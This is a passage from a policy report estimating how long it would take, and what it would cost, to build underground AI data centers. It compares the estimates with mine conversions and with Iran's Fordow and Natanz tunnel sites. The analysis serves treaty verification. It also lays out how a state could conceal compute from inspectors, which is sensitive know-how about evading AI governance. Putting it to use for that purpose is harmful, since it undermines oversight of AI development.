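| 1,000 MW | 2.3 million m³ | 18 + 77 + 18 = **113** | 12 + 48 + 12 = **72** | 6 + 24 + 6 = **36** |

At 10 MW, access and fit-out take six-sevenths of the typical schedule, so digging has little effect on build time. Using a short, level tunnel into a hillside for access would save several months. At a gigawatt, digging takes two-thirds of the time.

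The two large Asian projects are a useful check on the gigawatt figures. Hong Kong's contractor agreed in 2021 to remove 2.3 million cubic metres at Sha Tin by about 2027, or roughly 34,000 a month. At Jurong, the main contractor started in 2009 and still had three of the five caverns to finish in 2014, so the average for 3 to 3.5 million cubic metres was below 60,000 a month. The slow and typical schedules require 30,000 and 48,000 a month, in line with these projects, but the fast one requires 96,000, well above either. A government could probably dig faster than a civil contractor by working around the clock with more crews, but three years for a gigawatt still looks close to a best case.

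The amount of rock is at least as uncertain as the digging speed. At 48,000 cubic metres a month, a gigawatt site would take 16 months to dig using the low estimate of its volume (780,000 cubic metres) and nearly 16 years using the high estimate (9 million).

### More faces and the road out

Doubling the number of faces halves the digging time as long as trucks can remove the rock fast enough. The central estimate for a gigawatt site is 2.4 million cubic metres of solid rock, or 6.4 million tonnes at 2.65 tonnes per cubic metre. That is more than eight times as much spoil as at DUNE, and removing it would take about 318,000 truckloads of 20 tonnes each. The 150 MW site would need about 48,000 truckloads, and the 10 MW site about 8,500 if it has the long ramp.

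With 12 faces at the typical rate, the gigawatt site would send out about 250 loads a day. Over a 20-hour working day, one loaded truck would leave roughly every five minutes, and an empty one would return just as often. The next table gives the estimated months of digging for a gigawatt site at 4,000 cubic metres per face per month. For ramps, the estimates are based on a capacity of one loaded truck every three minutes, or 400 a day. The table also includes a hoist like DUNE's, with a capacity of 3,000 US tons a day.

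| Faces | One ramp | Two ramps | One hoist like DUNE's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 192 | 192 | 192 |
| 6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 12 | 48 | 48 | 90 |
| 24 | 30 | 24 | 90 |
| 48 | 30 | 15 | 90 |

One ramp can carry away the rock from about 19 faces, but a hoist can handle only six. Any crews beyond that would have to wait for rock to be removed. A gigawatt site with a single hoist like DUNE's would therefore need seven and a half years for digging alone, however many miners it employed. The same hoist would be just enough for the six faces of the 150 MW site.

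A conveyor in the ramp could replace many of the trucks. DUNE's surface belt could move 4,000 tons in a 10-hour day, so a similar belt running 20 hours a day would move 8,000 tons, nearly as much as a ramp full of trucks.

Each face also needs fresh air, power, drilling machines and a trained crew, which limits how many faces a site can work at once. DUNE's contractor had 145 people on site in early 2023 for three caverns, which suggests nearly 600 for 12 faces and well over 2,000 for 48. Crews must also dig tunnels to most faces before they can start work there, so a site works at full speed for only part of the digging period.

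### Fitting out some halls while digging others

Neither experiment did much fit-out during the digging. Hyper-Kamiokande began building its tank in August 2025, immediately after the excavation ended. Fermilab planned to start DUNE's fit-out in summer 2024, several months after the last rock came out (*LBNF/DUNE gears up for next stage of construction in South Dakota*, 2023). Everything at DUNE had to share one shaft, and the miners had to dismantle their machines and hoist them out.

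A gigawatt data center can overlap more of its digging and fit-out because it has 20 separate halls. At the typical rate, crews would finish digging the first six after about 14 months. With 12 months each for access and fit-out, those six halls could start running at 300 MW after an estimated 38 months, almost three years before the whole site was ready. If fit-out began only after all the digging had ended and then took two years, the full gigawatt would take 84 months instead of 72.

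The 150 MW site gains less, because its crews dig all three halls at once and finish them together. They could instead use side tunnels to dig one hall at a time from all six faces, and have the first 50 MW running after about 28 months instead of 37. Any overlap between digging and installation also requires a separate equipment entrance. Otherwise, transformers and racks would share a ramp with loaded trucks passing every few minutes, and electricians would have to leave for every nearby blast.

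### How long a surface site takes

The best-known fast build is Colossus, the data center xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. It reportedly took 122 days, according to Epoch AI, after xAI had heard it would take two years. But xAI used an existing building, a former appliance factory, and took shortcuts with power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the site had 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. Colossus is a better guide to how fast a data center can be fitted out than to how long a whole construction project takes.

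The same satellite study covered a more ordinary case, a 100 MW data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, broke ground in October 2024 and promised it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. By then the company had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, 26 months after the start. In the study, the usual time from concept to commissioning is 18 to 30 months.

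*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, analysed 20 American projects in Epoch AI's data. Projects that generated their own power took an average of 13 months from start to first operation, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The report considers these averages too optimistic for future projects, partly because the queues for grid connections have grown. Its final estimates for a 100 MW site are 18 months to first operation with on-site power and 30 with grid power, plus another year to reach full capacity.

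The midpoint of those two estimates is 24 months. A typical 150 MW underground site would start operating after 37 months, so going underground adds an estimated 13 months. The delay is about 19 months if the surface site would have had its own power, but 7 months if it would have waited for the grid, because crews can dig during the wait. On the fast schedule, the underground site takes 19 months, 6 more than the average surface project with on-site power.

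The gap is much wider for a gigawatt data center. According to Epoch AI, the Stargate site in Abilene takes around two years to reach 1.2 gigawatts. The typical underground schedule takes six years, which is four years longer, and even the fast schedule is one year longer.

Such delays would be expensive for a commercial owner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center $543 million over its lifetime, or about $5.4 million per megawatt. That is roughly the estimated extra cost per megawatt of building a 150 MW site underground. A covert program wouldn't lose rental income, but it would fall behind its rivals.

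A new generation of AI chips comes out every 12 to 18 months. A state that bought its chips when work on the halls began would therefore be one or two generations behind when a 150 MW site opened, and three to five behind when a 1 GW site opened.

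## What data centers in mines and bunkers have achieved

A builder who starts with an empty mine can skip the access works and the digging. On the typical schedule for a 150 MW site, that would cut the build from 37 months to the 12 months needed for fit-out. It would save proportionally less money, an estimated $2 million of the $5.4 million per megawatt that going underground adds, because crews would still have to bring all the equipment in through tunnels. Companies have run data centers in old mines and bunkers for many years, and their results help check both figures.

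### Five conversions

The best-known conversions vary greatly in floor area, but none comes near 150 MW of computing. Most of the capacities below are the owners' figures, and actual power use may be lower.

| Site | Former use | Depth | Floor area | Capacity now | Most advertised | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyers, Pennsylvania | Limestone mine | 67 m | 30,700 m² | up to 15.5 MW | 15.5 MW | Underground lake |
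| Lefdal, Norway | Olivine mine | 60 m below sea level | 120,000 m² | about 40 MW | 400 MW | Fjord water |
| Rennesøy, near Stavanger, Norway | NATO ammunition depot | Inside a mountain | 23,000 m² | up to 25 MW | 52 MW | Fjord water |
| Pionen, Stockholm | Civil defence shelter | 30 m | about 1,200 m² | about 1.5 MW | about 1.5 MW | Air coolers |
| Kansas City, Missouri | Limestone mines | 30 to 45 m | over 500,000 m² | no overall figure | no overall figure | Varies by tenant |

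Miners dug limestone at Boyers from 1902 until the early 1950s, according to Miller. The records company Iron Mountain now stores documents there and rents out part of the mine as a data center. Iron Mountain's *Western Pennsylvania Data Center* lists 15.5 MW of capacity, but the company's lease announcement (Iron Mountain, 2021) described about the same figure as the site's potential, so the installed capacity may be smaller. The underground lake that cools the computers covers 100 acres according to the company, but 35 acres according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Iron Mountain Data Centers*. Data Center Catalog's *Iron Mountain* puts the mine's developed space at 1.7 million square feet (158,000 square metres), about five times the area of the data center.

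The Rennesøy depot stood empty for years after NATO left in 1997. The municipality tried and failed to attract an international research institute, then leased the site to the data center company Green Mountain, which began operating there in 2013, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Military to Market* (2026). The municipality first had to rezone the land and check for landslides and weak ground. The six halls each hold a two-storey concrete building, and Green Mountain's *SVG-Rennesøy* lists a maximum IT capacity of 25 MW. An older listing, Cloudscene's *SVG-Rennesoy*, described the infrastructure as expanding to 2 × 26 MW.

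Pionen is much smaller. Bahnhof opened it in 2008 after more than two years of work. The old shelter was too cramped, so the work included blasting out about 4,000 cubic metres of extra rock. SubTropolis, the largest converted mine in Kansas City, has rooms about 5 metres high and 12 metres wide between square pillars. Warehouses and offices fill most of its developed space, and data centers occupy only a small part.

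Boyers has about 2,000 square metres of data center floor per megawatt and Rennesøy about 920, compared with 200 in the central estimate for an AI site. Both owners designed for ordinary racks that draw a few kilowatts each. With modern AI racks, the same floor space could support an estimated 153 MW at Boyers and 115 MW at Rennesøy, if the sites had enough power and cooling.

### Lefdal, the largest so far

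The largest published IT load in any underground data center is at Lefdal, on Norway's west coast. In March 2026, the investment company 3i Infrastructure, which was buying a majority stake, reported 37 MW in operation and 43 MW under construction. 3i Group's *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), filed with Norway's competition authority that July, rounds both figures to 40 MW. A larger underground data center could exist, because there is no public register and military sites publish nothing. A gigawatt is 25 times Lefdal's operating load. Lefdal would also be modest for a surface data center. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 221 MW of IT power at a single Chinese campus.

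Forty megawatts can still power a lot of computing by the standards of the proposed treaties. It could run an estimated 27,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. If one owner had them all, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 hours, 10²⁶ in eight weeks and 10²⁷, the highest proposed training limit, in a year and a half.

The mine's owners had an unusually good start because its large access road had already been dug. Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine* describes a spiral road 1,300 metres long, 14 metres wide and 8.5 metres high, which leads to six levels with 75 chambers. Digging that road today would require removing an estimated 155,000 cubic metres of rock, which would cost about $46 million at $300 per cubic metre. The builders put up separate buildings inside the chambers, and pipes bring cold water from the fjord to heat exchangers.

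*Data mining* (DCD, 2025), an account of a visit by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, reports that an installation is typically working about 12 months after the customer signs. *Lefdal Mine Data Centers* (Andersson, 2026), a slide deck by Lefdal's chief commercial officer, allows 9 to 16 months for a data hall. These times support the 12 months assumed for fit-out, but each hall holds only 10 to 15 MW. A 150 MW site would need at least ten halls fitted out at once, with enough electricians to work on them all.

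The evidence on cost is less solid. In 2021 the bank UBS, which was lending to the project, put the project's construction cost per megawatt 30% to 50% below the industry standard. Andersson's slides give the cost of building a 100 MW AI data center as 9 billion kroner, or about $9 million per megawatt, but it is unclear whether that is for the mine or for a typical Norwegian site. Either way, the figure is near the bottom of the usual range for surface construction. The 20% penalty assumed earlier for installing equipment underground may therefore be too high for a mine with a road this wide, though both UBS and Andersson have an interest in the mine looking cheap.

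### Intacture, a data center in a working mine

The Intacture data center is about 100 metres down in a dolomite mine in the Val di Non, in the Italian Alps. The mining company Tassullo still extracts rock there. *Take a look inside Europe's first underground mine* (Farrant, 2025) describes storage depots for apples, wine and cheese alongside the new computer rooms. The University of Trento owns 49% of Trentino DataMine, the company behind Intacture, and four local firms own the other 51%.

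Intacture is only partly a test of reusing old space, because its builders dug new halls to their own design. They removed 63,000 cubic metres of rock, according to GPI's *A European First from Italy's National Recovery Plan* (2026), a press release from one of the four firms. The two main tunnels are 170 metres long, 12 metres wide and 7 metres high. If each is that long, together they have about 4,100 square metres of floor and account for 45% of the rock. The rest presumably came from links, service rooms and a 40-metre vertical shaft that carries services up to an office building. This extra rock is then about 120% of the volume of the main tunnels, more than even the high assumption of 100% for tunnels and shafts in the volume estimates, although the mine already had an entrance.

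The partners founded the company in September 2023. Excavation took eight months, according to the Italian environmental news site Rinnovabili, and averaged about 7,900 cubic metres a month, close to the rate at DUNE. Crews finished digging in 2024, installed the equipment during 2025 and completed testing that December, 27 months after the founding, compared with a typical estimate of 28 months for a new 10 MW site. Intacture's crews had more rock to remove than that estimate assumes, but they started from an existing mine.

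GPI lists "6 MW installed capacity" for Intacture, but the provincial government's Italian announcement of the opening in June 2026, *In Trentino AI e supercalcolo sotto la montagna* (Provincia autonoma di Trento, 2026), gives 6 MW as the power at full operation. An earlier release, *Completate le opere fondamentali dell'infrastruttura tecnologica Intacture di Trentino DataMine* (Provincia autonoma di Trento, 2026), reports that the data center was running at 800 kilowatts in April and that the company planned to expand it in stages to 6 MW. GPI's "installed" is therefore probably a loose translation.

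The budget was €50.2 million, including €18.4 million from European recovery funds, according to the University of Trento's *Intacture, the Natural Home of Data* (2024). That is about $58 million, or $73 million per megawatt at the starting load and $9.7 million per megawatt at 6 MW. The 6 MW figure is probably too low as a final cost, since the owners may still have to buy equipment for the later stages. But the project also includes offices, an auditorium and perhaps the supercomputer, which don't belong in a comparison of building costs.

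Even at 6 MW, Intacture has 10,500 cubic metres of excavated rock per megawatt, more than the high estimate of 9,000. At $300 per cubic metre, the digging would have cost $19 million, a third of the budget, although Tassullo can turn the dolomite into building products. The ratio is high mainly because the tunnels will hold so few megawatts for their size. At 200 square metres per megawatt, they could hold about 20 MW, which would lower the ratio to roughly 3,100 cubic metres per megawatt.

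### Tencent's tunnels in Guizhou

The closest commercial parallel to a purpose-built site is in Guizhou, a province in southwest China, where the technology company Tencent keeps servers in five tunnels. The hill above them is 100 metres high, and the builders combined new excavation with natural caves, according to DCD's *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*. The entrances are about 15 metres high, and there are two floors inside.

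The Guiyang Municipal People's Government's *Gui'an's Tencent Qixing Data Center wins National Quality Engineering Award* (2024) gives a built-up area of about 30,000 square metres, room for 50,000 servers and an investment of 820 million yuan (about $117 million). Work lasted from September 2017 to July 2020, but the tunnelling took only four months. If the 30,000 square metres covers both floors, the tunnels have a volume of up to 225,000 cubic metres, and crews dug up to 56,000 cubic metres a month, compared with 48,000 in the fast schedule for a 150 MW site. The true rate would be lower, by an unknown amount, because crews did not have to dig the natural caves.

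The contractor Vertiv scanned the tunnels with lasers and had power, cooling and server modules built in factories, in containers sized to fit the caves. Workers then stacked the containers on site, according to Vertiv's *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*. This method moves much of the slow work out of the tunnels, but construction still took 34 months, close to the 37 estimated for a typical 150 MW site. Large vertical shafts let warm air rise out of the hill, which reduces the load on the fans, according to the Guiyang Municipal People's Government's *Gui'an data center wins Tien-yow Jeme Civil Engineering Prize* (2024).

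Tencent announced its figures in servers rather than megawatts. Assuming 300 to 500 watts per server, 50,000 servers would draw 15 to 25 MW. The next table uses that estimate to compare the tunnels with Intacture.

| | Intacture | Tencent's tunnels |
|---|---|---|
| Main floor area | 4,100 m² | 30,000 m² |
| Rock removed | 63,000 m³ | up to 225,000 m³ |
| Time spent digging | 8 months | 4 months |
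| Start to completion | 27 months | 34 months |
| Budget | $58 million | $117 million |
| IT load | 0.8 MW at first, 6 MW planned | 15 to 25 MW |
| Cost per MW | $73 million at first, $9.7 million at 6 MW | $4.7 million to $7.8 million |

Tencent's cost per megawatt looks similar to that of a surface data center in China. The $117 million total can't include the servers, which would have cost more than that even at $2,500 each, and it may also exclude some of Vertiv's equipment.

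The tunnels have 30,000 square metres of floor, exactly what the 150 MW reference site needs at 200 square metres per megawatt. A Chinese regional developer has therefore already built enough tunnel floor for about 100,000 H100s, as an ordinary civil project. However, Tencent didn't want that much computing inside the hill. The campus can hold 300,000 servers, but five-sixths of them are outside the tunnels, which store the company's most crucial data (Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023)).

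### Why the sites have stayed small

Neither space nor cooling has limited Lefdal's growth so far. At 200 square metres per megawatt, its 40 MW load needs only 7% of the mine's floor, and Oladimeji (2026) reports that most of the caverns are still unused. According to DCD, the heat exchangers already on one level can handle 90 MW, more than twice the current load.

The mine was short of customers for its first few years. DCD's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter officially opens* reported that 45 MW of power and cooling was available immediately, with more than 200 MW possible later. Six years after the opening, customers had reserved 20 MW. Some contracts were also small. Norway's national supercomputer Olivia, which the state company Sigma2 agreed to house there in 2021, has 304 Nvidia GPUs and draws 219 kilowatts.

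Power became more important once AI companies arrived. A connection to the regional 132-kilovolt network raised the mine's supply from 20 MW to 80 MW in 2023, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. By July 2026, customers had reserved all 80 MW. In the slides, Andersson names "powered land" as the hurdle for Norwegian data centers in general, and 3i Group counts another 5,500 MW of projects waiting for a grid allocation in Norway.

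Surface builders have to wait for connections to the same grid, yet they are building bigger sites. According to 3i Group, three of Lefdal's Norwegian competitors each have more than 100 MW under construction, and another is building a 300 MW facility. One of the three, Green Mountain, owns the Rennesøy halls. Its *SVG-Undheim* describes its new campus for a single AI customer, with 80 MW of IT capacity in two connected buildings 40 kilometres from Stavanger. A developer that can choose any plot near a strong power line has little reason to accept a mine's fixed location.

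A state would not need paying customers, but it would still need the power. If its mine had a 20 MW connection, it would have to wait for a new line, as Lefdal's owners did.

### Drone strikes and new proposals

Miller says the March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers shocked the industry into discussing protection in conflict zones. There is little evidence yet that the strikes have led to many orders. 3i signed its first agreement to buy into Lefdal nine days after the strikes, but a deal of that size takes months to negotiate. The company's announcement promotes long contracts and growing earnings and does not mention bombs or drones.

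When Lefdal's owners expanded the power supply in 2023, before the strikes, they put the transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain, partly to protect them from drones. Other European projects also predate the strikes. ServerNews' *Первый ЦОД, построенный в действующей шахте, открылся в Доломитовых Альпах* (2026) lists an initial €40 million investment that Cegeka announced in 2025 for an underground data center in Belgium, and a February 2025 plan for a former underground arms factory in Sweden. Bahnhof is converting a second bunker, in Gothenburg.

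The most ambitious proposal is Renaissance, from an American company founded in 2026. Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, reports that it is designed to hold up to 1,000 MW of IT load on 30 acres, without grid electricity or municipal water. Thirty acres is about 121,000 square metres, so at the central estimate of floor area the computers and their support rooms would need at least two storeys. The site would also have to generate an estimated 1,400 MW itself. The company calls its performance figures design targets and hopes to sign its first agreements in early 2027. No one has built a Renaissance site, so the design is not evidence that a gigawatt data center can work underground.

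The $64 million bunker that Semafor reported in February 2025 was also only a price quote. Larry Hall, owner of the Kansas company Survival Condo, had priced a data center with executive living quarters for a cryptocurrency firm. The cheapest version cost $45 million and had 11 floors of living quarters and four for computers, only one of which would be in use at first. The builders who spoke to Semafor cited no completed projects. Hall's pricing is no guide to the cost of an AI site because the space was mostly residential and no power capacity was stated.

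One security expert told Semafor that copying data to several places protects it well for a fraction of the price of a bunker. That works for a bank's records, which is one reason the market for bunkers is small. A training cluster is harder to protect this way, because a second copy of the data doesn't replace thousands of wrecked chips.

### What a mine does not supply

Computers need clean, fairly dry air, and many mines are wet. Provincial officials say Intacture's dolomite is free of humidity, but that is good luck. A wet mine needs permanent pumping, as a new cavern does, and an abandoned mine below the water table may have flooded completely. Lefdal is 60 metres below sea level, so it also needs dependable drainage.

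The roof needs a fresh inspection as well, because data center staff may work below it for decades. Old bolts rust, and pillars can shed rock from their sides until they are too thin. Crews can add bolts and sprayed concrete, but these repairs reduce the time and money saved by reusing a mine. DLA Piper lists heavy metals, fuel and leftover ammunition among the pollutants a buyer may find at former military sites.

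Entrances matter more as racks get heavier. Lefdal's managers expect to receive factory-built units within three to four years that are 6 metres long, 3 metres wide and about 16 tonnes in weight. A truck could take one down Lefdal's access road. The shaft cage that supplied crews at DUNE could carry 2.7 tonnes, so a mine with a similar shaft would need a new ramp or a much stronger hoist. A new ramp would add the year of access works back to the schedule.

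Power lines with enough capacity are the largest item most mines lack. A big mine may have 10 or 20 MW for its crushers, fans and pumps, while the 150 MW site needs 210 MW. Lefdal was fortunate here too, since DCD reports up to a gigawatt of hydroelectric and wind power in the region.

### How many mines are big enough

The 150 MW site needs 30,000 square metres of floor at the central estimate, which is a small area for a room-and-pillar mine. A mine that extracts 500,000 tonnes of limestone a year from rooms 8 metres high opens about 24,000 square metres annually (500,000 ÷ 2.6 tonnes per cubic metre ÷ 8 metres), so it would create the necessary floor in about 15 months. Lefdal, Boyers and SubTropolis each have more than 30,000 square metres, and SubTropolis also has more than the 200,000 square metres needed for a gigawatt.

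Far fewer mines would meet the other requirements. The following estimate starts from an assumed 1,000 room-and-pillar mines worldwide, working or closed, with at least 30,000 square metres of level floor. The United States alone has about a hundred working underground stone mines, so the true number could plausibly be from 300 to 3,000. The shares of mines that meet each requirement are also assumptions.

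| Requirement | Share that meets it | Mines left |
|---|---|---|
| Enough level floor | | 1,000 |
| Dry, or cheap to keep dry | one half | 500 |
| Sound roof and wide rooms | one half | 250 |
| Entrance for trucks and transformers | one half | 125 |
| 210 MW of power close by | one fifth | 25 |

About 25 mines would then suit a 150 MW data center without major new works, or between 8 and 75 allowing for error in the starting number alone. Lefdal is probably one of them. Its owners have reinforced the last stretch of the grid connection to 200 MW, and with their efficient cooling, 150 MW of computers would need only about 173 MW in total. They would still have to install more transformers and fit out several more halls.

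A state willing to build a power line or a power station could choose from all 125 mines. If one in five of them has the 200,000 square metres of floor needed for a gigawatt, 25 mines worldwide are large enough, and very few of those are likely to have 1,400 MW of spare power nearby.

A government could use only the mines on its own territory, and many countries would have none that qualify. Large countries with long mining histories, such as China, Russia and the United States, probably have several each. Governments license mines and usually keep plans of them, so inspectors with access to those records could identify most of the same mines.

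## What Fordow and other hardened state sites show

Governments have been digging protected facilities into mountains since the early Cold War, and the largest are far bigger than any data center in a mine. Governments didn't need customers for these sites and often built them in secret, so they are closer than Lefdal or Boyers to what a state evading an AI agreement would build. Fordow, Iran's uranium enrichment plant in a mountain about 20 kilometres north of Qom, is the best documented.

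### Fordow's ten years of construction

*The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) reconstructs the original plans for Fordow from documents that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018. Iran's military planned a hall 250 metres long and 13 metres wide for rows of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast to enrich uranium. It wanted the plant to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. The military scheduled the work from September 2001 to March 2004, but the planners recorded no progress in the first half of 2002.

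Iran gives a later date. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that its atomic energy organisation took over an existing site in the second half of 2007 and only then began building the plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) cites satellite images of construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. The seized documents contradict Iran's claim that the tunnels originally had another purpose, but the work does seem to have come in two stages. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington research group Albright heads, dates the start of the second stage. It falls between June 10, 2006, when an image showed no activity, and June 17, 2007, when another showed a good deal.

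IAEA inspectors first entered Fordow in October 2009, 28 to 40 months after the second stage began. They found pipes, cables and mounting pads for 16 cascades, enough for about 3,000 centrifuges in total, but no centrifuges had been installed. This pace was about what one would expect from the estimated schedule for a new 10 MW data center, which is 28 months in the typical case and 42 in the slow one, although Fordow's crews already had some tunnels. Iran began enriching uranium there in December 2011, nearly ten years after the first digging and about five years after the second stage began.

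Digging probably took little of that decade. If the hall is 8 metres high and the other tunnels double the volume, crews removed an estimated 52,000 cubic metres of rock. Working from one face at 4,000 cubic metres a month, they would need 13 months, and at $300 per cubic metre the digging would cost $16 million. Albright and colleagues attribute the early delays to an overambitious schedule, the American invasion of Iraq and the intensive inspections that began in Iran in 2003. Later, Iran had to redesign the plant because other governments had found it.

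### How other governments found it

For many years, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, France and Israel knew about the tunnels at Fordow but could not agree on their purpose, so they called it an "enigma site". In late 2007 one of the four noticed work in satellite images that looked more suspicious, and another then gathered more information, probably from human sources. By early 2009 they had details of the equipment being installed, including the cascade pipes, and were confident that Iran was building an enrichment plant.

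Iran disclosed the Fordow plant, then under construction, in a letter to the IAEA on September 21, 2009. It had kept the plant secret from all but the most senior officials in its own atomic energy organisation. *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs* (Cotovio and Lendon) says Iran apparently knew by the time of the letter that Western agencies had found the site. Four days later, the American, French and British leaders announced the discovery.

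The exposure did not stop the project, though it came more than two years before the plant enriched any uranium. Iran called Fordow a civilian plant, let inspectors in and finished building it, changing its declared purpose several times. By early 2014 it had installed about 2,700 centrifuges and was running 696 of them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal Iran stopped enriching uranium there, and according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), 1,044 centrifuges stayed in one wing. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually reversed these steps. In May 2025 the plant again had about 2,700 centrifuges and was enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapon grade.

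A state caught digging a data hall could respond in the same way, by declaring it and inviting inspectors in. The inspectors could then monitor the chips, but the state would keep a protected hall where it could resume forbidden work if the agreement collapsed.

### The strike of June 2025

On June 22, 2025, American B-2 aircraft dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs on Fordow. The GBU-57 weighs 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes) and can reportedly penetrate 60 metres of ground before it explodes. Fordow's main halls are an estimated 80 to 90 metres deep, so a single bomb was unlikely to reach them.

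The attackers aimed at the plant's ventilation instead. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes six craters above a shaft that led into the centrifuge hall. Aircrews dropped the bombs in pairs so that the second bomb in each pair fell into the hole made by the first. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites Five Months After the 12-Day War*, count two damaged shafts. Iran had already put concrete pads over the shafts to strengthen them.

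The main enrichment halls at Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment site, are only about 8 metres below ground, and two GBU-57s seem to have gone straight into one of them. At Fordow, 80 metres of rock forced the attacker to use six times as many bombs and to know exactly where the shafts were. A buried data center's air shafts would be just as exposed as Fordow's.

No outsider has entered Fordow to assess the damage. The IAEA expected it to be very significant because centrifuges break easily when shaken. Iran built roads to the bomb holes and put up a crane in July 2025. By November it had filled the holes and removed the crane, and soil still blocked the tunnel entrances. In October 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the bombed sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran hasn’t tried to repair nuclear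 facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). Inspectors were still waiting for access in November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

At Isfahan, a third nuclear site, the United States fired cruise missiles at the tunnel entrances without trying to reach the halls. That damage was quicker to repair. By November 20, 2025, one of the three entrances appeared open, with two thick barriers outside to stop a missile from flying straight in. A blocked entrance would close a data center for weeks or months, but the chips might survive.

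### Fordow's floor and power

Fordow's main hall covers 3,250 square metres, about 60% more floor than the 10 MW reference site needs and about a ninth of what the 150 MW site needs. The hall seems to have been large enough for its purpose. Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, allows one square metre per centrifuge, so 3,000 of them would nearly fill it.

Iran has not published the plant's power use, but its output gives a rough figure. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* credits the IR-1, Iran's basic centrifuge, with about 0.8 SWU a year. The average power in kilowatts is then

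power = centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year × kilowatt-hours per SWU ÷ 8,760

Modern commercial plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Assuming Iran's cruder machines use 300, 3,000 of them would draw an estimated 82 kilowatts. Even at 2,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly what the older gaseous diffusion method used, they would draw about 0.7 MW. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* reports that Iran later ran six cascades of IR-1s and seven of the newer IR-6. Iran Watch assumes 6.6 SWU a year for an IR-6, so at 174 machines per cascade and 300 kilowatt-hours per SWU, these cascades would draw about 0.3 MW in total. Fans, lights and pumps add to these figures, and a fair range for the whole plant is 0.1 to 1 MW.

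| | Fordow | 10 MW site | 150 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main floor area | 3,250 m² | 2,000 m² | 30,000 m² |
| Power for the whole facility | 0.1 to 1 MW | 14 MW | 210 MW |
| Power per square metre | 30 to 310 W | 7,000 W | 7,000 W |
| Time from start to operation | almost 10 years, or about 5 from the restart | 28 months | 37 months |

The last two columns and Fordow's power are estimates. At the top of its range, Fordow would use as much electricity as seven or eight modern AI racks. The same hall could hold about 16 MW of computers and would then need about 23 MW in total, at least 23 times what the centrifuges drew.

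### The tunnels south of Natanz

Iran has dug two more tunnel complexes in the mountains about 2 kilometres south of the Natanz plant. Analysts noticed the older one almost at once. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *New Tunnel Construction at Mountain Adjacent to the Natanz Enrichment Complex*, reported it on July 9, 2007, from a commercial satellite image taken four weeks earlier. They could see two new roads going up the mountain but not the tunnel entrances. Iran has never explained what the complex is for. It lay dormant for more than a decade before Iran slowly began using it again around 2020.

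The newer and larger complex is under a peak that Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. In July 2020 a fire, probably sabotage, wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. The head of Iran's nuclear program then promised a bigger replacement "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz" (Rodgers, *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*). Crews started work that year. The halls could also house an enrichment plant, and Albright, Burkhard and Hannah (2022, *Iran’s Natanz Tunnel Complex*) expected them to be deeper than Fordow's.

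Published estimates put the depth at 80 to 100 metres, but CSIS considers them weak because they are based on the size of the spoil piles outside, and a tunnel produces the same amount of spoil whether it slopes up, slopes down or runs level. The height of the mountain does not establish the depth either. Its peak is 1,608 metres above sea level, about 650 metres higher than Fordow's, according to figures in The Jerusalem Post. The extra height would allow more rock cover only if the entrances were not also higher, and even then it would show only how much cover was available, not how much the builders used.

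Radar images show three phases of work: heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and since then more activity on the site's roads than at any earlier time. Crews have paved roads, strengthened entrances and removed spoil, which suggests that they have mostly finished digging and are fitting out the inside. Israeli intelligence reportedly claimed that Iran moved centrifuges into the site in autumn 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this, but doubted that the site was ready to enrich uranium.

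Pickaxe Mountain has been under construction for almost six years, and there is no evidence that it is operating. The slow schedule for a 150 MW data center is 57 months, or less than five years. The comparison is loose because nobody outside Iran knows how much rock crews removed. The estimates for AI sites also assume a well-equipped builder in a hurry, while Iran was under sanctions, went through two wars in that time and may not have had enough centrifuges to fill the halls sooner. Ground conditions also caused problems. Water has been flowing from the main eastern entrance for a long time, and Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, think unexpected geology may explain why crews left that entrance until last.

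Iran kept building at Pickaxe Mountain even though satellites have observed the site since the first months of digging. On June 17, 2026, Iran signed a memorandum with the United States promising to keep its nuclear program as it was, but construction continued at a high rate while the memorandum applied. In late November, President Trump said the United States would "definitely" hit the mountain if it resumed large-scale attacks.

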